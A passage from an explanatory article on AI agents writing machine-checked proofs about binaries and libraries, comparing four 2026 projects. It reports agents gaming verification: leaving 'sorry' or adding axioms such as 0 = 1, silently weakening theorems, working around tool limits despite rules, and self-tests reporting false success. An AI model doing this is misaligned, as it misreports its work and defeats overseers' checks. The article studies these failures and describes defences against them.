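Chaudhuri and colleagues divided the work on Signal in a similar way. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote proofs worked on their own. Andrews and Zhang also had AI do the review. A function in their CPython project counts as finished once an agent that did not do the work agrees that it is sound. This scales better than human review, but two agents can share a misunderstanding.

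*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes the day-to-day process of this kind of work. Claude Code wrote part of a proof in Rocq, compiled it, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for many hours unattended. In about four days it produced roughly 7,800 lines proving one stage of a compiler correct. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of the proof code, but chose each next goal and explained the reasoning in ordinary language when the model got stuck. A comparable proof had taken several months to write by hand. The model could copy a technique from that earlier proof, which would not be possible for a first proof about glibc's start-up code.

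### What the checker has to rule out

Suppose an agent tries to prove a string comparison correct and forgets the case where one string is the beginning of the other. Lean rejects the proof and shows the missing case. The agent has lost some time, but no false theorem has got through. However, there are ways to make the error message disappear without proving anything:

```lean
theorem strcmp_correct : StrcmpSpec := by sorry
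axiom shortcut : 0 = 1
```

An agent could leave `sorry`, a placeholder, where a proof is missing, or add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. With 0 = 1 as an axiom, the agent could prove anything. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if one of its lemmas still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals both shortcuts by listing every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. Three standard axioms of Lean's logic are harmless in this list, but `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is unfinished.

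Proofs about machine code need many facts about fixed-size numbers, such as the earlier one that SF ≠ OF exactly when *a* < *b*. Lean's `bv_decide` command can prove such facts automatically, but it runs compiled code for part of the calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The manual describes `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, although using it means trusting Lean's compiler as well. In current versions of Lean, each of these calculations adds an axiom with `_native` in its name, so running `#print axioms` on Zellic's theorem shows whether it relies on any of them.

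An agent can also change the statement it is trying to prove. Paraskevopoulou warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For example, an agent stuck on `strcmp` could add the assumption that both strings are empty, and Lean would accept the proof because the weaker statement is true. This does little harm in a lemma, because any proof that uses the lemma would have to show that its own strings are empty, and would fail. But nothing else in the project uses the final theorem, so people have to read that statement and every definition it depends on.

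This reading is necessary even when nobody has tried to cheat. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3: *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it can succeed, so someone would notice the mistake. The mistake is easier to overlook when the statement is true but about the wrong thing. Xena reports that OpenAI released about 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

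The Lean manual recommends a tool called `comparator` for checking AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly this statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. It compiles the proof in isolation because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while compiling. For a theorem like Zellic's, the statement file would have to include or import the execution model, so someone must still review the model.

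Running the checker can take a lot of computing power and memory. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which soon failed because the computer ran out of memory. The proof compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Running code on variables

Leip says the project includes "substantial proof machinery" for reasoning about the model. The methods described below are standard for proofs about machine code, and Zellic's may differ in detail.

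Symbolic execution means running instructions with variables in place of numbers. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* has a convenient example, 30 RISC-V instructions that add two 256-bit numbers. Registers hold only 64 bits, so the code adds the numbers in four pieces and carries from one to the next, as in addition on paper. The register `x12` holds the address of the first number, and the second begins 32 bytes later. If *a* and *b* are the lowest pieces, the first five instructions have these effects:

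| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| load from `x12` | `x7` = *a* |
| load from `x12` + 32 | `x6` = *b* |
| add | `x7` = (*a* + *b*) mod 2⁶⁴ |
| compare | `x5` = 1 if `x7` < *b*, else 0 |
| store at `x12` + 32 | memory there = (*a* + *b*) mod 2⁶⁴ |

A lemma has to show that the fourth instruction calculates the carry. If *a* + *b* is less than 2⁶⁴, then `x7` is at least *b*, so `x5` is 0. Otherwise, `x7` wraps around to *a* + *b* − 2⁶⁴. This is less than *b* because *a* is less than 2⁶⁴, so `x5` is 1.

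Once the proof has dealt with all 30 instructions, it can replace them with a summary. The precondition says what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition says what holds afterwards. The notation {*P*} code {*Q*} means that every run that starts the code in a state satisfying *P* reaches its end in a state satisfying *Q*. If *A* and *B* are the full 256-bit numbers, the summary is:

{`x12` = *p*, with *A* at *p* and *B* at *p* + 32}

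addition code

{`x12` = *p* + 32, with *A* at *p* and (*A* + *B*) mod 2²⁵⁶ at *p* + 32}

zkSecurity's full specification also lists the four other registers that the code overwrites. The proof that follows it has only 20 lines. Roessle and colleagues generate similar summaries for blocks of x86 code, together with proofs that each summary matches the individual steps.

Memory makes symbolic execution harder. When code writes a byte to address *u* and then reads from address *v*, it gets the new byte if *u* = *v* and the byte already stored at *v* otherwise. The proof has to consider both cases unless the precondition determines whether the addresses are equal. Ten independent comparisons like this would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Ravindran's group at Virginia Tech considers finding suitable preconditions one of the two main challenges in building a symbolic execution tool for x86.

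### A string comparison, proved in full

Symbolic execution isn't enough for a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input. The following invented x86 routine compares two strings byte by byte, using the same method as musl's `strcmp`:

```
       xor   ecx, ecx                  ; i = 0
loop:  movzx eax, byte ptr [rdi+rcx]   ; eax = s[i]
       movzx edx, byte ptr [rsi+rcx]   ; edx = t[i]
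       cmp   eax, edx
       jne   done                      ; the bytes differ
       test  eax, eax
       je    done                      ; both strings end here
       inc   rcx                       ; i = i + 1
       jmp   loop
done:  sub   eax, edx                  ; result = s[i] - t[i]
       ret
```

Let *s* and *t* be the strings at addresses *p* and *q*, and let *m* and *n* be the positions of their first zero bytes.

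The precondition is that `rdi` = *p*, `rsi` = *q*, the process may read *s*[0] to *s*[*m*] and *t*[0] to *t*[*n*], and `rsp` points to a valid return address.

**Postcondition.** The routine has returned without changing memory, and there is a position *k* such that:

- *s*[*j*] = *t*[*j*] ≠ 0 for every *j* < *k*
- `eax` = *s*[*k*] − *t*[*k*]
- either *s*[*k*] ≠ *t*[*k*], or both bytes are 0

The last condition rules out a routine that stops too early and declares "cat" and "car" equal after two letters.

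The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the process reaches `loop`. If *i* is the value of `rcx` at that moment, the invariant is:

`rdi` = *p*, `rsi` = *q*, memory and `rsp` are unchanged, and *s*[*j*] = *t*[*j*] ≠ 0 for every *j* < *i*

The first instruction sets *i* to 0. There is no *j* below 0, so the condition on the bytes holds automatically. Nothing else in the invariant has changed.

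The process can safely read both *s*[*i*] and *t*[*i*] because *i* ≤ *m* and *i* ≤ *n*. If *i* were greater than *m*, the invariant would imply that *s*[*m*] ≠ 0, but *s*[*m*] is 0 by definition. The same argument shows that *i* ≤ *n*.

If the bytes differ, `cmp` sets ZF to 0, so `jne` jumps to `done`. The subtraction gives *s*[*i*] − *t*[*i*], and the postcondition holds with *k* = *i*.

**Both bytes are 0.** `cmp` sets ZF to 1, so `jne` doesn't jump. `test` also sets ZF to 1, and `je` jumps to `done`. The result is 0, and the postcondition again holds with *k* = *i*.

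**If the bytes are equal and not 0**, neither conditional jump happens, and the routine adds 1 to *i* and returns to `loop`. The invariant already covered every position below the old *i*, and this case covers the old *i* itself, so the invariant holds for the new value.

**The loop ends.** In the last case, *s*[*i*] is not 0, so *i* was less than *m*. Each repetition therefore lowers *m* − *i* by 1 without making it negative. The routine executes at most 8*m* + 9 instructions. For "cat" and "car", it executes 23.

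In Lean, each of these cases also involves the exact rules for flags and addresses. The EVEX version can satisfy the same postcondition, but its main loop handles 128 bytes at a time and needs a more complicated invariant.

### From functions to a whole run

Two summaries fit together if the first postcondition guarantees the second precondition:

if {*P*} *A* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *B* {*R*}, then {*P*} *A*, then *B* {*R*}

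In the PIN program, a successful `fgets` leaves a string in the buffer that ends within its 16 bytes. This meets the precondition of `strcmp`, so the proof can replace the whole `strcmp` call with its postcondition. `strcmp` returns 0 only if the line is "4071" followed by a newline, and the program calls `puts("open")` only if the result is 0.

The summary of the start-up code needs two possible outcomes:

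{Linux has loaded the program}

start-up

{the process is at `main` and has printed nothing, or has stopped early and has printed nothing}

A postcondition normally describes only the final state, but a process can't undo its writes, so if the output is empty at the end of start-up, it was empty throughout. From the first outcome, the proof continues through `main` and `exit` to `exit_group`. The second outcome is the stuck or crashed run that Zellic's theorem permits.

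Another static binary may contain the same `strcmp` at a different address, so a reusable lemma should hold for any starting address, as zkSecurity's does. Each jump in the short loop above encodes only the distance to its target, so the loop's bytes are the same wherever the linker places them. The distance between two glibc functions can change from binary to binary, so when one calls the other, the lemma needs a variable for that distance.

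### Evidence from liblzma

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for this way of working. The researchers verified parts of liblzma, the compression library used by the popular xz tools. They worked in Rocq on C source code, so the figures don't transfer directly to x86 binaries, but the division of labour is similar.

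Claude Code agents completed proofs for 22 functions involved in decompression and five supporting functions. The largest function, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines of C, and its 183,268-line proof took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Each theorem rules out invalid memory accesses and shows that, if the function returns, its result agrees with a mathematical model that people approved. The theorems don't show that the functions always return.

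Before the agents attempted the largest proof, the researchers compared the model with recorded runs of the real program and found errors that required six corrections. An agent could then edit only its assigned proof file and could not change definitions or theorem statements. If a goal was impossible to prove, the agent had to explain why and propose a correction without making it.

In one case, an agent got stuck on a proof about a loop that processes a file in chunks, some compressed and some copied unchanged. The approved invariant allowed the program to be about to copy a chunk while its inner decoder was only partly prepared for a compressed one. The agent explained why this blocked the proof, argued from the C code that this state never occurs, and proposed a stronger invariant. The person responsible approved it, and agents then had to prove the new condition at nine places in the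 code.

Despite the written rules, agents sometimes treated a proof that took too long to check as a fault in the tools and tried to work around it, so the researchers added scripts that block certain commands or remind the agent of the rules. Checking a single file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. The team divided the largest proof among many files so that several agents could work on it at once. After the proofs were complete, agents made most of the files they worked on at least 30% faster to check.

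Much of the proof's length came from repetition. In the 28 files split off from the main proof, only about 2% of the lines were steps of symbolic execution, and about 42% belonged to blocks that appeared word for word in more than one proof. One argument about the decoder's state appeared 63 times, partly because a macro in the C code that saves this state expands to 32 copies, which make up about 65% of the function after translation. Compilers also copy short functions into their callers, so proofs about binaries can be repetitive for the same reason. The main proof for the 98-line `lzma2_decode` needed only 4,590 lines, largely because that function calls the inner decoder, so its proof can use the inner decoder's specification.

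The C-level proofs also left gaps that a proof about a whole binary has to close. Shlyakhtun and colleagues assumed specifications for `malloc` and `free`, and their function theorems don't by themselves show that separately maintained specifications agree. For a theorem about a complete run, Lean has to check each of these connections. A binary proof can also use the program's jumps as they are, whereas Shlyakhtun and colleagues had to rewrite parts of the C code because their tools didn't support some of its jumps. Their result therefore applies to the original library only if both versions behave the same.

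The study found that in one case liblzma adds 0 to a null pointer, which is undefined behaviour in the C standard the researchers used. At the machine level, adding 0 to address 0 gives 0, and a binary proof only has to cover the instructions the compiler produced.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues did not have the logs to calculate how many hours people spent on review or what the agents cost. They also had no comparable project done by people alone, so they could not determine how much labour the agents saved.

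## Other machine-code proofs written with AI in 2026

Three other teams published AI-written proofs about machine code within about two months of Zellic's. Kaashoek and Zeldovich released their proof of the xv6 kernel in September. Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about open-source libraries on 22 October, and Google DeepMind published its work on the messaging service Signal on 10 November. None of the proofs covers x86, but each goes further than Zellic's in some other respect.

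### Anthropic and Theorem: fuzz tests as theorems

A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies a short function, called a fuzz harness, that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. An invented harness for a compression library might be:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
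    buffer packed = compress(data, size);
    buffer copy = decompress(packed);
    assert(copy.size == size && memcmp(copy.bytes, data, size) == 0);
    release(packed);
    release(copy);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove that such tests pass for every input under 64 MB, instead of running them on random inputs. The developers' existing test serves as the specification, so nobody had to write one. For the harness above, the theorem implies that decompression always restores the original data.

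The pipeline works as follows, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*:

1. A compiler turns the library and the harness into one static RISC-V binary. For C and C++ code, it also adds sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access or undefined behaviour.
2. The pipeline combines the binary with Theorem's models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that this program never crashes.
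3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched binary, and Claude proves that one.

The sanitizers make "never crashes" a much stronger property. A C program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually keeps running with whatever byte is there. A sanitizer surrounds each array with forbidden bytes and checks every access, so the same mistake stops the program. The sanitizer can still miss an access that jumps over the forbidden bytes into another array.

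However, people rarely run binaries with sanitizers, which make programs much slower. A proof about the instrumented binary does not by itself cover the ordinary one, since a compiler bug could affect only the ordinary binary. Lim and colleagues mention proofs that a program is "trace-equivalent across builds", which may extend the result to the ordinary binary.

In simplified form, the theorem for each harness is:

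for every input *x* under 64 MB, all kernel responses *k* and every memory layout *m*: run(*x*, *k*, *m*) exits normally

Here *k* and *m* range over everything the model permits. This is stricter than Zellic's theorem in one respect, since it doesn't let the process crash during start-up. It also rules out infinite loops. Anthropic can raise the 64 MB limit, but it would then have to regenerate the theorem and repeat the proof. The model is also restricted to single-threaded static programs with a fixed memory budget, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

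### The scale and cost of the library proofs

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

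Language model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. At ten tokens per line, the finished proofs alone would be about 1.8 billion tokens, and the agents also had to read code and error messages and write attempts that failed. Lim and colleagues put the token cost first among the things that must improve before verification can become routine. They also suggest reusing proofs about code that several programs share. The savings could be large, because static linking puts some of the same musl code into each of these binaries.

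Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom use because small inputs are much faster to test.

The agent can patch the code, and the easiest way to make a library never crash is to have it reject every input. To discourage this, the pipeline penalises patches and gives the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. For example, if the agent proved that a patch changes the result only for files that declare a negative length, a reviewer could see that ordinary files are unaffected. The pipeline also logs every patch for an audit.

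A theorem about a patched binary doesn't protect anyone until the library's developers accept the patch and users install it. Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets it could not prove. Lim and colleagues count 32 libraries with public proofs, about a quarter of the 123. Outsiders can run the checker on those but must trust Anthropic about the rest. Anthropic may have a good reason to hold back the other proofs, since a patch shows attackers where to find a bug that users still have.

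How much a theorem guarantees depends on the harness, which may call only a few of the library's functions. Even the round trip in the invented harness is a fairly weak property. A `compress` function that returned its input unchanged would pass, and so would one that wrote files no other program could read. Claude proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. Conformance rules out both failures, but somebody first has to turn the RFC into a formal specification.

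The project also included a source-level proof. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal definition of the language. To test whether the definition matches CPython, Anthropic compared the Rust interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

### AlphaProof Code: the secrecy of Signal messages

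Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for specifying and verifying software, proved a property of a 64-bit ARM build of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol that keeps Signal messages secret. The property was of a different kind from the absence of crashes, because a messaging program could send every user's keys to an attacker without crashing.

The protocol has two stages. In the first, called PQXDH, two phones agree on a secret key over a network that an attacker may control. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, they keep replacing that key as they exchange messages. Both stages use methods intended to resist attacks by quantum and ordinary computers.

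A simplified ratchet explains two of the properties that Chaudhuri and colleagues proved. Let *k*₀ be the first shared key and H a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. For message number *i*, both phones calculate

message key = H(*k*ᵢ, "message")

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ, "next")

and then delete *k*ᵢ and, after using it, the message key. An attacker who steals *k*₅ can calculate *k*₆ and all later keys, but would have to reverse H to get *k*₄. Earlier messages therefore stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

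To protect later messages, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret *s* and include it:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ, *s*)

An attacker who knows *k*ᵢ but not *s* can't calculate the new key. This property, called post-compromise security, restores secrecy after a theft. The other two properties are the secrecy of the key from the first stage and authentication, which means an attacker can't pose as one of the users.

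Cryptographers usually prove such properties of a protocol's design, which doesn't show that a program follows the design. If a programmer forgets to replace *k*ᵢ on both phones, the phones can still exchange messages and ordinary tests pass, but an attacker who steals the key can read the whole conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

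They used two kinds of cryptographic proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect lock and shows that no sequence of allowed operations gives the attacker the secret. A computational proof is closer to reality. It gives the attacker any efficient algorithm and limits the chance of success, for example in telling a real key from a random one:

|Pr[correct guess] − ½| ≤ ε

Here ε is a very small number, and ½ is the chance of guessing correctly without any information. Both kinds of proof assume that the underlying operations, such as H, are secure.

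### How AlphaProof Code accepts a proof

The specifications matter more here than in Anthropic's project, because no existing test checks for forward secrecy. The specifications and the model of ARM instructions make up the 26,000 trusted lines. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, which prevented an agent from weakening the theorem unnoticed.

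The process took four weeks, according to Schock (2026) in *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung*. The technical report gives a total of about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the description of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". DeepMind also said that people had to review about 1% of the code. The 26,000 trusted lines are 0.4% of 6.5 million but 0.9% of three million, so the lower total may come from an earlier count or from only part of the proofs.

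To test the system, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. The results also show that the specification rules out these two bugs, although two is a small sample and the researchers knew in advance that the bugs were there.

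EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary is a small test program for sessions and messages between two people, so the proofs don't cover all of `libsignal`. A bug in group messaging or in the app's own code could still expose a conversation.

### xv6: verifying the kernel itself

Zellic and Anthropic both assume how the operating system behaves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the kernel of an operating system, xv6, so their proof relies only on a model of the hardware. xv6 is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching, and it was not designed to be verified.

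Their main theorem is about what appears on the console of a computer with eight processor cores. It covers the kernel, the shell and a few small programs, and the power may fail at any moment. It specifies the output for some commands but not others:

| The user types | What the system may print |
|---|---|
| `echo hello world` | "hello world", or a listed error such as "exec echo failed" |
| `echo again > f`, then restarts and searches `f` for "a" | "again", or a listed error |
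| `seccomp xx`, which runs an unverified program in a sandbox | anything until the next restart, then only what the theorem allows |
| `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | anything, even after a restart |

Even in the last case, the kernel keeps its own data consistent. The proof also shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that a power failure leaves the file system consistent.

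The theorem contains only safety properties, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich respond that anyone can start xv6 in an emulator and see output. This shows that the theorem doesn't hold only because nothing happens, but it doesn't show that every command eventually finishes. The proof also doesn't rule out processes leaking data to each other.

### How the xv6 proof handles several cores

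The eight cores run at the same time, and the model divides each instruction into smaller steps. For instance, before a core loads a number from memory, it may have to read several entries of the page table, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones. Another core can change an entry between two of these reads.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid listing all the possible orders by using concurrent separation logic, a method in which each part of a proof owns part of the state. The statement *a* ↦ *v* means that address *a* contains *v* and that whoever owns the statement may use that address. If *A* and *B* run at the same time on separate parts of the state, the basic rule is:

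if {*P*₁} *A* {*Q*₁} and {*P*₂} *B* {*Q*₂}, then {*P*₁ ∗ *P*₂} *A* ∥ *B* {*Q*₁ ∗ *Q*₂}

The symbol ∗ means that the two conditions hold for separate parts of the state, and ∥ means "at the same time as". So two proofs about separate memory also hold when the two pieces of code run together.

Data shared between cores needs a lock. Suppose a lock protects the kernel's list of free memory pages. A core that acquires the lock also acquires ownership of the list, and must return the list in a valid state when it releases the lock. While the core holds the lock, the proof can treat the list as if the computer had only one core.

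Processors may also delay writes. The model represents memory as a numbered log of all writes, and each core has a timestamp, the position up to which it must have seen the log. A read may use any position from the timestamp onwards, although a core always sees its own writes. The earlier example in which two cores both read 0 works out as follows:

| Position | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 0 | *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 |
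| 1 | core 1 writes 1 to *x* |
| 2 | core 2 writes 1 to *y* |

Both timestamps are still 0. Core 1 can read *y* as of position 1, before core 2's write, and get 0. Core 2 can read *x* as of position 0 and also get 0.

A fence instruction between the write and the read prevents this. It moves each core's timestamp to that core's own latest write, so core 1 must use position 1 or later and core 2 must use position 2. Core 2 then finds *x* = 1. The model also lets a core reorder its reads, which x86 doesn't permit, so a model of x86 threads could use stricter rules.

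The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. Claude Code wrote the proofs, but the two researchers planned the approach in detail and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and errors in the tools they used.

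### The four projects compared

| Project | Machine and C library | Program | Property | Proof assistant | Scale | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leip (Zellic and V12) | x86, glibc | one Linux program in the main result | a security property; every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way | Lean | about six weeks to the first release | one processor model; no threads or dynamic linking |
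| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V, musl | 239 fuzz tests for 123 libraries | no crash or failed check on inputs under 64 MB | Rocq | about 180 million lines, a few weeks | covers only what each fuzz test does; no threads or dynamic linking |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues (AlphaProof Code) | 64-bit ARM | test program for `libsignal` | secrecy and authentication of messages | Lean | about 6.5 million lines, four weeks | only sessions and messages between two people |
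| Kaashoek and Zeldovich (xv6) | RISC-V hardware; no Linux or outside C library | a kernel and several small programs | correct console output; the kernel stays consistent | Rocq, later also Lean | about 1.6 million lines, 102 days | does not show that anything eventually happens |

Zellic's contribution is a proof for x86 and glibc, which servers are far more likely to run than RISC-V and musl. Anthropic's theorems also cover programs until they exit, so covering a complete run does not by itself make Zellic's result new.

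Anthropic has covered far more programs than Zellic. Zellic has shown that its framework can handle a substantial proof, but not yet that the hundredth binary will take little effort. Anthropic's pipeline generates each theorem automatically, so adding a library mainly takes computing time. Zellic could do something similar, because the same fuzz harnesses also compile for x86.

AlphaProof Code proves the deepest security property of the four, because forward secrecy covers everything an attacker might work out, not only what one process does. Properties like this require experts who understand the protocol, so they would be hard to produce for hundreds of libraries at once.

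The xv6 proof is the only one of the four that handles several cores running at once. Unlike Zellic's proof, it does not assume that the kernel responds to system calls as the model specifies. Removing that assumption for Linux would be an enormous project, because Linux has thousands of times as much code as xv6. The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per machine instruction, compared with 33 in the example from Anthropic's project. The comparison is rough because the two projects use different proof methods, but threads would probably make Zellic's proofs considerably longer too.

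Theorem's Linux model is in Rocq and Zellic's is in Lean, so neither project can directly use the other's proofs. The choice of proof assistant is a smaller barrier than it used to be, though. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their entire development from Rocq to Lean. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post.

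## What a reader must still trust

Lean's check rules out faulty steps in the proof, but Zellic's theorem could still mislead someone about the real program if any of the following were wrong.

| Part | What an error could do | When someone has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | make the theorem true but useless | for every program |
| The execution model | make the theorem true only in the model | whenever the model gains a rule |
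| Lean's kernel and the computer running it | let Lean accept a false theorem | whenever Lean changes |
| Linux and the processor | let the real process do something the model forbids | for each kernel version and type of processor |
| The match between the checked file and the installed one | leave the theorem describing a different program | for every release |

Leip treats the checker and the execution model as one-time work. That is nearly true of the checker, but the model needs a new rule whenever a program uses an instruction or system call it doesn't yet cover, and someone has to check that rule. Each new program should take less work as the collection of rules grows.

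### Errors in the statement

Lim and colleagues use an invented library to show how a correct proof can miss a bug. The library lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. It stores the size of the data in `cap` and the current position in `pos`. In simplified form, its read function is:

```
read(len):
    if pos ≥ cap: return 0
    if len > cap: len = cap
    copy len bytes, starting at data[pos]
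    pos = pos + len
```

The third line should limit `len` to `cap − pos`, the number of bytes left. Suppose the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice:

| Call | `pos` before | Bytes left | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| first read | 0 | 64 | 0 to 39 |
| second read | 40 | 24 | 40 to 79 |

The data ends at byte 63, so the second read copies 16 bytes that belong to something else. The library's fuzz test reads only once, when `pos` is 0 and the faulty limit happens to be right. Anthropic and Theorem's method would correctly prove that the test never crashes on any input under 64 MB, but the bug would remain.

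Lim and colleagues propose tests that turn their input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls. Such a test tracks whether the data is open, because reading after closing would be the caller's mistake, not the library's. One input produces the sequence "open, read 40, read 40, close", and the proof fails on that input. The researchers had AI agents extract the usage rules of 29 libraries from code and documentation, checked the resulting tests by hand, and published them as open challenges. Proofs about these tests are much harder because the sequence of calls can be arbitrarily long.

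This criticism hardly affects Zellic's main result. The theorem is about a complete program, and if that program reads twice, the runs the theorem covers include both reads. The criticism would apply if someone concluded from the theorem that glibc itself is free of bugs, because one program uses only a small part of glibc in a few ways.

Assumptions that nothing can satisfy are a more relevant danger. Gunton examined Lean proofs about how the zkVM SP1 handles RISC-V instructions in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026). Succinct, which develops SP1, and the security firm Nethermind had announced proofs for 62 instructions, but Gunton counted complete and correct proofs for 51.

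One of the faulty theorems concerned `SLTI`, which compares a register with a constant. A copying mistake had given it two assumptions about the same number, that it is 0 and that it is 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem although it covered no cases. A search for `sorry` or added axioms would not have revealed this. Alex Hicks found the mistake by having an AI agent list the assumptions of every theorem and judge whether they were reasonable. The same audit found four theorems that compared instructions for loading two or four bytes with the rule for loading one.

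An assumption can also hide a bug. The RISC-V instruction `JALR` adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0, and jumps to that address. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue at 1000. SP1 left out the step that clears the bit, so it could not produce a certificate for a program in which the sum was odd. The theorem about `JALR` assumed that the sum is divisible by 4, which excluded odd sums. RISC-V's official tests found the bug.

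Even experienced researchers can overlook such an assumption in their own work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about power failures was empty because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long design document that they hadn't read in full. They learned of it when they asked an agent to archive the finished parts of the project and it replied that this part was unfinished. They found another problem through their automatic list of axioms, where an agent had added an axiom because it couldn't prove a claim about creating files, which was unprovable because of a bug in xv6.

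Zellic could rule out contradictory assumptions by proving that at least one permitted run reaches `main`. That proof can't show that the property is the one the program's owner needs.

### Errors in the model

Official models can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the RISC-V model that the organisation responsible for RISC-V has adopted, which its developers wrote in Sail, a language for describing processors. They found an error in how the model updates page tables. Each entry in a page table has a bit that marks it as valid and another that the processor sets when a program uses the page. In the model, two cores could do the following:

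| Step | Action | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | core 1 reads the entry | valid, not yet used |
| 2 | core 2 clears the entry to free the page | not valid |
| 3 | core 1 writes back its old copy, now marked as used | valid, used |

After step 3, a program could again access a page that the kernel had freed. The correct rule makes core 1's read and write one indivisible operation that checks whether the entry is still valid. The researchers found the error when they couldn't complete a proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was real. The model had permitted something that a correct processor never does, which is the safer kind of error.

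The model's Lean translation had a more dangerous error. When Sail evaluates "*A* and *B*" and *A* is false, it skips *B*. The Lean version always evaluated both, so if *A* was false and *B* changed a register, the Lean model made a change that a real processor would not. An agent noticed the error while moving the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean.

Neither error directly affects Zellic's result. The operating system manages page tables, so a model of ordinary programs doesn't include them, and a fault in a translation of the RISC-V model doesn't affect rules for x86. But an x86 model in Lean could contain a mistake like the one about "and".

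Testing can find many such mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Each program left its results in 4,096 bytes of memory. For every result they observed, they had to prove that the model could produce it too:

results observed in test *t* ⊆ results the model permits for *t*

This testing catches a model that leaves out real behaviour, but not one that permits too much. They counted a test as passed if the model got stuck, because they had separately proved that xv6 never gets stuck. Zellic could not do the same for instructions in glibc's start-up code, because its theorem permits stuck runs there.

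*Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026), which describes another RISC-V model in Rocq, reports that the official tests were essential for catching the developers' subtle misreadings of the specification. It also matters who writes the tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built programs for checking the answers of automated solvers. In one case, the agent's own checks reported full success although its rules accepted an invalid proof. In another, the tests for a parser still passed after reviewers had deliberately broken it in three ways. Independent review and comparison with other programs revealed mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. Zellic built its framework with AI models, so tests by people who did not help write the rules would be especially valuable.

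### What the model leaves out

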